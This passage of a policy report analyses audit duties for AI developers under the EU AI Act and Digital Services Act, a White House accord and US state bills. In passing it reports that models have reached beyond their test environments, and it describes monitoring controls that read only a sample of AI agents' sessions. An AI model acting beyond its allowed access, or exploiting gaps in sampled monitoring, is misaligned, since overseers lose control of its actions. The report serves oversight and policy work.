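Neither record shows whether audits reduced harm, because nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on hiring discrimination in New York or illegal content on EU platforms. The records also don't show that the audits achieved nothing, since companies may have fixed problems before an auditor arrived or stopped using a bad tool without telling anyone.

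The EU audit system will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission has designated it as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's auditor will have to decide whether the company has identified and reduced the systemic risks of a language model. If the auditor gives no assurance on how the algorithms are designed or operate, as was the practice in the first rounds, the report will leave out most of what people want to know about ChatGPT.

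## Audit duties for AI developers in the United States and Europe

Audit duties for companies that develop AI are newer and weaker than those in New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act, which regulate particular uses of algorithms. In the United States, the most prominent is a voluntary commitment that six companies made at the White House in September 2026. The EU's AI law is binding but lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves.

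### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The administration calls AI of any kind "Super Intelligence". In December the White House listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

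The accord is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
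- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The external auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, while a SOC 2 auditor also judges whether they are suitably designed. Suppose a developer intends its monitoring software to read 1% of the sessions in which AI agents work on the developer's code. If the software does so, an auditor who kept strictly to the accord's wording would have nothing to report, even though the other 99% of sessions go unread.

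The clause on hacking is more demanding because it concerns what the models do. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so an auditor could count such incidents and check how the company found them. However, the developer decides which kinds of access it intended.

Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The accord states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but it doesn't require anything to be published. If the auditor finds a failure, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes it, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

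### An auditor before the standards

On 3 December the White House announced dates for these commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place. It also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for completing an audit.

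The companies therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before they have to know what the auditors will measure. Without suitable criteria, an accountant could not yet agree to give an opinion on compliance with the accord's standards, but auditors can still do useful work in January.

An auditor could start by listing every model the company runs, including those no customer uses, and asking the company to preserve its logs, because a later audit can't recover deleted logs.

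The auditor could also test the existing controls directly. For example, if staff plant 100 staged break-ins in the records of AI agents and the monitoring software flags 60, the board would want to know, even if no standard sets a minimum detection rate. The auditor could also check whether all six companies keep the promises in their published safety frameworks.

Having the auditor review drafts of the new standards would be valuable but risky. If a draft requires staff to investigate unauthorised access "promptly", the auditor should point out that two people could disagree about what this means. But if the auditor also suggests 72 hours, and later reports that the company met that standard, the auditor is partly assessing their own advice. It would be safer for the auditor to identify untestable wording and let the company replace it.

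Under the December statement, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, each company is to hire its external auditor "to monitor model safety". In September, the auditor's task was to assess the company's controls. An auditor who watches a model every day and raises the alarm becomes one of those controls, and someone else would have to audit that work. The statement may just be loosely written, but the contracts that companies sign this month should specify whether the auditor is to monitor models or assess controls.

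The January board meeting will also be too early for the committee to learn whether the company follows its standards. If the standards take effect on 31 January, even a three-month audit period would run until the end of April, and the report might follow in June. In January the committee can find out only whether the company has an auditor and a set of standards, and perhaps whether the standards look sensible.

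### Who writes the standards and what they leave open

The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices together. They will communicate with the government's AI task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, so at least one member knows how public supervision of auditors works.

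If each company wrote its own standard, the results would be impossible to compare. One company might require staff to investigate unauthorised access within a day and another within a month, and both could get a favourable report. Desai warns that auditors could differ too, so that two developers fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. A joint standard would solve this, but six competitors are likely to agree on whatever the least prepared of them can manage. Under either approach, the public could comment only if the companies invited it to. A joint minimum standard that outsiders can comment on, with stricter rules at companies that want them, seems the best available option.

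Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals would be knowledgeable critics with a motive to find fault. But they can't see each other's internal records, and each has a reason to go easy on the others if it expects the same treatment.

Some basic terms are also unsettled. The companies' new controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", which 凤凰网科技 reports are not yet fully defined. The accord doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets or what level of assurance the auditor must reach. It also lets companies use an "auditor or evaluator", although these are different jobs. A company could hire a laboratory to run 2,000 dangerous prompts and claim to have met its commitment, even if the laboratory never examined its internal controls. A strict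 reading of the accord rules this out, because the evaluator has to assess the controls, but nobody has the authority to enforce that reading.

The federal government also reviews frontier models, under a separate voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework. Publishing it would at least show auditors which risks the government already looks for.

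### The case for the accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord was meant to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as its makers intend. He called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

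There is a reasonable argument for this. If the six companies meet their deadlines, each will have an external auditor three months after signing, which no legislature has achieved. Nobody yet knows which tests of frontier models will still be useful in two years, and a company can revise an internal standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. The board committee also matters, because it reads the auditor's findings and has power over management. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and a legislature would write a better law after seeing a year of audits.

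That last benefit depends on publication, because if six auditors report privately to six boards, lawmakers will learn only what the companies tell them. The companies could largely fix this themselves by publishing the auditor's name, the standards, the scope of the work and the conclusion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the deal's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and without publication outsiders would have little evidence against that summary.

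### How audits dropped out of state bills

State legislators have tried to require audits of frontier developers since 2024. The clauses did not survive in the best-known bills.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those that pass the same computing threshold and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 after amendments in 2026 |
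| Audit clause | Annual independent audit from 2026 | A draft had annual audits from 2030; the final law has none | An early version had annual audits; the final law has none |
| What the public sees | A redacted audit report | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

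SB 1047 had the most complete audit clause. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer complied with the law, described any failures, judged the developer's internal controls and signed the report. A state agency would have issued rules for auditors, and the attorney general could have requested the unredacted report. The bill would also have penalized auditors who knowingly misrepresented important facts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people use them.

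SB 53's requirements are milder. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its precautions against them. For each new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. This could give the White House accord some legal force in California. If a company writes its new internal standards into its framework and then ignores them, the state attorney general can seek penalties. That risk gives a cautious company an incentive to keep the standards in a separate document.

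California has a different audit duty that will apply to many AI companies. Privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 require larger businesses that handle a lot of personal information to have an annual cybersecurity audit. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue must complete their first audit, covering 2027, by April 2028. The auditor must be independent but may be an employee if the head of the audit reports to an executive who does not run cybersecurity. The company sends the state a signed statement that it completed the audit, but not the report. Because the duty concerns the protection of personal information, an auditor would probably examine how a chatbot company protects stored conversations, but not whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

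The federal government may limit what states can do. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against varying state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." The order directs federal agencies to look for conflicts with state AI laws and challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. The White House has proposed that Congress do so without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted that plan without adding an audit duty of its own, the accord would be most of what remained.

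### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want the government to license private organisations to check AI developers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve these organisations, and a developer certified by one would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

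Under this system, the government would set the results it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Private organisations would design tests and rules to achieve those results, and would apply for a licence. Each developer would choose a licensed organisation and follow its rules. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any organisation that does poor work.

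This plan addresses two weaknesses of the accord, because someone outside the industry decides who may check a developer, and the developer gets a concrete reward for passing. Private organisations could also update their tests faster and pay experts more than an agency could, and they could compete to find cheaper ways of achieving the same safety.

Verifiers could also compete on leniency. Developers would choose and presumably pay their verifier, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, who also needed a certificate to work. To notice bad verification before a disaster revealed it, the government would need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to move out of government. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might have a perfect record for years.

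Legal protection for certified developers makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a certified model causes $50 million of damage because its developer ignored an obvious flaw and the verifier missed it. If the certificate is a complete defence, the victims recover nothing from the developer, but if it only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, they can still win by proving otherwise. The presumption is the better design because it rewards developers for submitting to a check but lets courts correct a bad one. A developer that hid evidence from its verifier should lose the presumption too.

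### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A developer must show that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before selling it, a process the EU calls conformity assessment. For some systems, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

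| System | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, credit, education and most other uses on the high-risk list | The developer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems on the list, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the developer if it fully applies harmonised standards | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product | From 2 August 2028 |
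| The most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

A company that sells software to screen job applicants will assess its own compliance. It has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It then signs a declaration, puts the EU's CE mark on the product and enters it in a public database. Customers receive instructions but no auditor's report. Authorities can later demand the product's technical file, take the product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

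New York requires an independent audit of hiring software but sets no minimum result, whereas the EU sets requirements and lets the company judge whether it meets them. A résumé screener that selects women at 0.4 times the rate of men could be used in New York without breaking the audit law, and in the EU it could be used until an authority reviewed the company's documentation.

A notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documents, and gets access to the training and test data. If that is not enough, it can run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years for uses on the high-risk list, and the body must return for periodic audits. A significant change to the system requires another assessment. This process is closer to a full audit than anything US law requires of AI developers, but it will apply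 to a small minority of AI systems. Tolliver's refund agent would probably need no assessment, because refunds are not on the high-risk list.

### Why the standards matter so much

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding parts of the law. Companies may comply in other ways but must then prove that their method is good enough.

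An "appropriate" level of accuracy is too vague to be a suitable criterion by itself. The standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, including how to measure accuracy and what to document. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If the standards are not delivered or are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead.

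Whether a biometric system needs an independent assessment also depends on harmonised standards. Without one, the developer has to use a notified body. When the standards are ready, a developer that applies them in full may assess its own system, so finishing them could reduce the number of independent assessments. Self-assessment is defensible for a mature product like an electric kettle, where a detailed standard leaves little to judge. The case is weaker for face recognition, where a company can follow every step and still choose test photographs that make its system look better than it is.

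### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced, and presumes this of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a code of practice that explains how to do this. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

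Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, with two main exceptions. A developer may skip the evaluation if its model is as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar enough. The second could excuse many companies while evaluators are scarce, though a developer that relies on it must allow for the added uncertainty when it assesses the model's risk.

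The evaluators test the model but do not give an opinion on whether the company complies with the code. The developer sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk, within the code's guidelines. But the results go to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, in a report on the model, whereas an auditor under the White House accord reports to the company's board.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and can demand access for them, including to source code. These experts have no obligations to the developer, which avoids the conflict of interest in most other AI audits. This power matters most for companies that have not signed the code of practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta has since promised in Washington to hire an external auditor, but nobody there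 can fine it for choosing a weak one.

### Whether buyers and insurers could do it alone

Laws require few audits of AI developers, but customers and insurers could make audits common anyway. The best evidence for this is SOC 2, which software companies buy because their customers ask for it, though no general law requires it. Sustainability assurance also spread widely among large US companies that mostly had no legal duty to obtain it.

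Tolliver is an example of both how this works and where it fails. Its agent's wrong payments cost 300 shops $810,000 a year, or an average of $2,700 each. If an independent test of the agent's refund decisions costs $40,000, no typical shop would pay for one. But Tolliver could commission a single test, share the result with all its customers and raise each shop's annual fee by $133. A few large shops could get the test for everyone by refusing to sign without it. The 10,800 shoppers whose valid claims the agent refused can't apply this pressure, because they aren't Tolliver's customers and each refusal saves a shop money.

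Insurers also have too little incentive to require audits when their policies cap payouts. Suppose a $1 million audit would halve the yearly chance that a frontier model causes a $10 billion disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The audit would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, well above its price. But if the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million, the audit saves the insurer only $50,000 a year, too little to justify requiring it. The developer might pay for the audit if courts could make it cover the rest of the damage, but it can't pay more than it owns. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, as some have begun to do for general business liability.

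Even when no law requires an audit, demand for one depends partly on law. A hospital asks its software suppliers for security reports because privacy law makes the hospital responsible for patients' records. Insurers care about an AI agent's mistakes because courts award damages for them. If legislatures gave AI developers broad immunity from lawsuits, much of this demand would disappear.

Market pressure will probably make audits of AI products common where a customer bears the loss and can refuse to buy. It has already produced many SOC 2 reports, including identical and rushed ones that worry the AICPA. For stolen model weights, undisclosed internal models and harm to people who aren't customers, no buyer has both the motive and the power to demand a thorough audit. Governments could use their own buying power to require audits for some of these risks. A defence ministry could make a security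 audit of the developer a condition of a large contract without a new statute, and it has more reason than most customers to worry about who might steal the weights.
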